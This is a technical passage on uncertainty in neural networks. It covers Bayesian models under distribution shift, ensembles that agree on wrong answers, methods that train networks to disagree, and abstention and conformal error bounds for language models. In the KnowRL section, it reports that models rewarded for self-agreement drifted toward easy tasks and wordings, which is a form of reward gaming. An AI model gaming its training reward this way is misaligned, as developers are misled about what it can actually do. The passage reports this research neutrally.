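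An ensemble may miss some of the hypotheses that fit the data, because the training procedure determines which ones its members learn. Networks trained in the usual way tend to learn simple rules regardless of their initial weights. Ten networks trained on the tank photographs might all sort by brightness, so the ensemble would represent only one hypothesis. Variational methods have a similar weakness, because a single bell curve per weight usually describes only the region around one solution.

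### Weights that the data never constrain

HMC follows the real posterior closely, but it can be less accurate than ordinary training when the test images are corrupted. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Ordinary training looks for the single most probable setting of the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. When the test photographs were heavily pixelated, it got 44% right and the ordinary network got 69%. On handwritten digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing when fog or extra brightness was added to the images, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%.

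The cause is easiest to see in the digit images, where the corner pixels are always black and so have the value zero. The network multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, so the weight on a corner pixel never affects a training prediction. The data therefore provide no evidence about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior.

Suppose 100 such pixels feed into one unit of the network, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. On the training images these pixels contribute nothing. If fog raises all 100 to 1, their total contribution varies between sampled networks with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so it pushes these useless ones to zero, and fog in the corners then has no effect.

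Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. Rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves such relations and did the Bayesian networks little harm, while adding noise breaks them and did much more.

These figures are for learners that always answer. The Bayesian posterior is easier to defend as a representation of ambiguity. The training digits don't show whether the corner pixels matter, and the sampled networks disagree about it. The ordinary network in effect ignores those pixels, which is right for fog. But if a mark in the corner changed the correct label, all ten members of an ordinary ensemble would ignore it and agree on the wrong answer. A learner that could abstain might make good use of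 the Bayesian disagreement, although it would probably ask about many foggy digits that an ordinary network reads correctly.

Izmailov and colleagues' remedy is a prior with less variance in directions in which the training inputs don't vary. It works by building in the assumption, implicit in an ordinary network, that those directions are irrelevant. With this prior, the Bayesian networks performed about as well as ensembles in several tests, but they still did worse than a single ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast.

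Better sampling hasn't solved the problem. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) introduced a learned sampler whose predictions closely match HMC's. Its accuracy also fell sharply as corruption increased, and an ensemble beat it at every corruption level.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) changes the posterior instead. Its method, VIDS, lets the prior depend on the new input, so that the distribution over weights widens when the input is unfamiliar. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods. *VIDS-Seg* (2026) extends VIDS to outlining structures in children's heart scans. It argues that a standard posterior can't become more uncertain about an input far from the training data, because that input plays no part in computing it. This argument is too strong, because the predictions can still become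 more uncertain while the distribution over weights stays fixed, as they did for the foggy digits.

VIDS is trained on unusual subsamples of its training data to learn how to respond to shifts. This may help when a shift changes how common certain inputs are, but no subsample of the tank photographs contains an American tank in sunshine.

### When all the networks agree

Ensembles reveal some ambiguity that a single network doesn't show. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Two networks in the same group almost never differed significantly in accuracy, yet the networks in a group gave some patients different diagnoses. One group disagreed on 1.2% of its blood-cell images, and another on 50%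 of its breast ultrasounds. Withholding a diagnosis when too few networks agreed made the remaining diagnoses more accurate.

Lockfisch and colleagues also found images that every network in a group got wrong, which checking for disagreement can't detect. They mention a known result that, in a well-calibrated ensemble, two members disagree about as often as one of them errs. A hospital could use this to estimate its error rate without labels, but only while its patients resemble the ones in the training data. If an ensemble had learned brightness, its members would all misclassify sunny American tanks in the same way, so this method would estimate an error rate of zero when the true rate was 100%.

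Ordinary ensembles can agree even on inputs that fit none of their categories. In Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues' *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), an ensemble of five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave an average of 1.05 different labels per ordinary image and 1.23 per photograph of something outside all the categories. Rubinstein and colleagues retrained only the last two layers to save computation, so fully separate networks might have disagreed more.

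A network's confidence also doesn't show which of several solutions it has found. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that adapts a network to new, unlabelled photographs by making its predictions more confident. They ran it five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The runs were almost equally confident, with average entropies between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most confident run was the second least accurate. Shamsi and colleagues' own method keeps several adapted versions of the network and pushes them to differ. They designed it to improve accuracy, which rose by a few points, and not to flag ambiguous cases.

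In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) tested a setup closer to the tank case. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and added a colour that identified the class, either across the whole image or in a single pixel. They trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on zeros, which belong to none of the classes. When the whole-image colour appeared in at least 95% of the training images, the networks gave confident and conflicting answers for most zeros, and mutual information was close to its maximum. When every training image had the single coloured pixel, the networks disagreed at first but agreed again as training continued.

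The disagreement over zeros is a useful warning that something is unfamiliar, but the counterpart of a sunny American tank would be a 2 in the colour of the 7–9 class. Three networks that all classify by colour might well disagree about an image whose colour matches no class, and still all put that 2 in the wrong class. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann themselves point out that networks can learn a shortcut without any conflict if they all learn the same one.

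*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes how a learner that chooses its own questions can miss the cases that would correct it. If it has learned a misleading cue, its uncertainty depends on that cue too, so it will be confident about exactly those cases and won't choose them.

Checking nearby inputs can catch some further cases. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) flags a case if equally accurate models disagree about it or about near-equivalent versions of it. An applicant for whom ten models all predict "accept" could still be flagged if small, permissible changes to her data made them disagree. One limitation acknowledged in the paper is that the scores describe what a particular class of models can't predict reliably. The method would find little disagreement if all ten models had learned to rely on a photograph's brightness,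 because a small change to the photograph doesn't turn sunshine into cloud.

### Training networks to disagree

If ordinary training keeps finding the same rule, designers can reward the networks for finding different ones. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that works like this:

1. The designer gives one network two output layers, or *heads*, which share everything before them. Both heads learn to label the training data correctly.
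2. The designer also supplies unlabelled examples from the setting where the system will work. Training pushes the two heads' answers on these towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer says nothing about the other's.
3. A person labels a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that does better.

Rewarding independence is better than rewarding disagreement, because a head that reversed the other's answers would always disagree while relying on the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled pool contains equal numbers of all four kinds of tank picture. If both heads use brightness, their answers share 1 bit of information, even if one head reverses the other's answers. If one head uses brightness and the other uses tank type, they agree on half the pictures and share 0 bits, so the training favours this pair. But if the pool contains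 only the two kinds of picture in the training set, the brightness and tank-type rules give identical answers, so the training no longer favours heads that learn different rules.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a problem similar to the tank problem. Their training pictures showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land, while the unlabelled pictures included the other combinations. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest.

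| Method, with two heads or networks | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better network | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that neither ordinary network had learned to rely on the bird. Extra labels can identify the better hypothesis only if the learner has found it. DivDis normally used 16 labels to choose the right head, but one was enough in another test, where each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck.

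DivDis would therefore flag a sunny American tank if it had many unlabelled battlefield photographs in which brightness and tank type didn't match as they had in training. The operators wouldn't need to know in advance that brightness was a problem. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the share of unlabelled examples on which the misleading rule and the true one agree. DivDis did best when the rules agreed on half. A rival method, which trains its networks to disagree on every unlabelled example, did best when the rules never agreed. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and it approached chance as the share neared 100%.

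Results also depended on the network's architecture and pretraining, and using the second-best choice of either instead of the best lowered scores by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from training more than two heads or networks, although in principle a larger number should cover more hypotheses. Their evaluation favors the methods because it assumes that someone will always pick the best hypothesis found.

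Training heads to be independent is a problem when few of the unlabelled pictures are revealing, because independent heads have to disagree about half the time. If only one unlabelled picture in a hundred shows a tank in unexpected weather, the heads can become independent only by disagreeing arbitrarily about ordinary pictures. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) addresses this with a training objective that rewards confident disagreement on some of the unlabelled inputs and lets the networks agree on the rest. The user can then use a few labels to choose one network, or keep them all and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

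Rubinstein and colleagues tried to avoid using separate unlabelled data by training their ImageNet classifiers to disagree on the hardest training images. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted images, each of the five classifiers gave a different label even to ordinary images, so a learner that asked whenever they disagreed would have asked about everything. A finer score, based on the classifiers' probabilities, was still slightly higher for corrupted images than for ordinary ones. Another version was much better at separating familiar from unfamiliar content. It gave an average of 1.36 different labels to ordinary images and 4.68 to photographs of plants and animals outside its categories.

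When the members of an ensemble have learned different rules, averaging their predictions can obscure those of a good rule. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) uses a few labels from the new setting to give more weight to the members that predict them best. This resembles Bayesian updating over an explicit list of hypotheses, except that the hypotheses come from training.

All of these methods still need informative data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies learners that train on several environments and look for features whose link to the label stays the same across them. If the misleading cue behaves the same way in every environment, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If the cue varies in enough different ways, learning becomes possible. In one setting, the number of examples needed falls with the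 square of how strongly the cue varies, so doubling the variation cuts the number to a quarter. A few photographs from a third day, with the weather reversed, would help more than thousands from the first two.

### Confidence in language models

Calibrated confidence, learned abstention and provable error limits are separate properties, and a test of one is easy to mistake for evidence of another. A model's confidence may be well calibrated even if it never declines a question. A model may also learn to decline questions without distinguishing the ones it would answer wrongly. Language models can write "I don't know" as easily as any other phrase, so the phrase alone doesn't guarantee anything about their errors. A developer can sometimes prove a limit on a model's errors even when its confidence is poorly calibrated.

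*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns an approximate posterior over the small set of extra weights that developers often add when they adapt a language model to a task. To test calibration, the paper adapted a model to one set of questions and measured the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on others. For subjects far from the original questions, the gap was 11.1 percentage points in computer science, 12.9 in health, 16.5 in law and 20.4 in engineering. A method applied after training had larger gaps in every subject except engineering, where its gap was 12.8 points. The Bayesian-LoRA gaps are far too large for an operator who wants to apply Chow's rule and treats an error as a thousand times as bad as asking a question.

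Calibrated confidence would still not show why a model is uncertain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about music, notes that the probabilities from a single run can't distinguish an ambiguous question from one the model hasn't learned to answer. Training several models was too expensive, so the paper's method gives one model the same multiple-choice question several times with the options in a different order. If the model's answer changes with the order, it probably hasn't learned the answer. But every run uses the same weights, so reordering the options won't expose a mistake that the model has firmly learned.

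Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. "Who won the World Cup?" has no single answer until somebody names the sport and the year. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) has models answer several clarified versions of a question and measures how much the answers differ. This measure detected underspecified questions better than the alternatives did for every model tested on both of the paper's text datasets, one of which had 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 clear ones. The clarified versions serve as a hypothesis class, and the method will miss an ambiguity if none of them reveals it.

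### The habit of saying "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models so often guess. A model can't work out arbitrary facts such as birthdays from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong right after that training. Later training could teach it to decline instead, but most of the popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore only raise the score, even if its chance of being right is 1 in 365.

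They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam.

OpenAI illustrated the problem in September 2025 with the results of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

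| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

Under the usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, o4-mini did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each wrong answer instead subtracts one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more often. It was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so its abstentions were far from a reliable guide to which questions it could answer correctly.

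*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions, including many that a model should decline to answer because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or essential details are missing. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe the leading models of late 2026.

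Developers can also train models directly to judge which tasks they can do. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, invent tasks and then judge eight times whether they could do each one. The reward was the share of the eight judgements that agreed with the majority. After 30 rounds, Llama's score on a test of whether its judgements were consistent had risen from 33.6% to 43.0%, a relative improvement of 28%. On an external set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. Qwen improved by similar amounts.

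The outside test suggests that the models learned something real. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a model can do the task, so a model that called every task feasible would earn the maximum. Kale and Dhami noticed their models drifting towards tasks and wordings that made agreement easy, and added filters to stop it.

### A bound on wrong answers

Conformal methods can put a limit on a language model's errors without looking inside it. Suppose a developer has 999 questions with known answers, and the model gives each of its own answers a confidence score. She sets a threshold below which the model must decline, high enough that it would answer at most 49 of the 999 wrongly. If the next question is exchangeable with these, the probability that the model answers it wrongly is at most

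(49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%

As with prediction sets, the scores don't have to be calibrated. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) scored answers by how well a model's repeated attempts at a question agreed. They found that, on standard question sets, the method kept the rate of wrong answers within the chosen limit.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over all questions, including the ones the model declines, and it no longer holds if users start asking about something new. None of these methods for language models provides a KWIK bound, which would have to hold for any questions users chose to ask.
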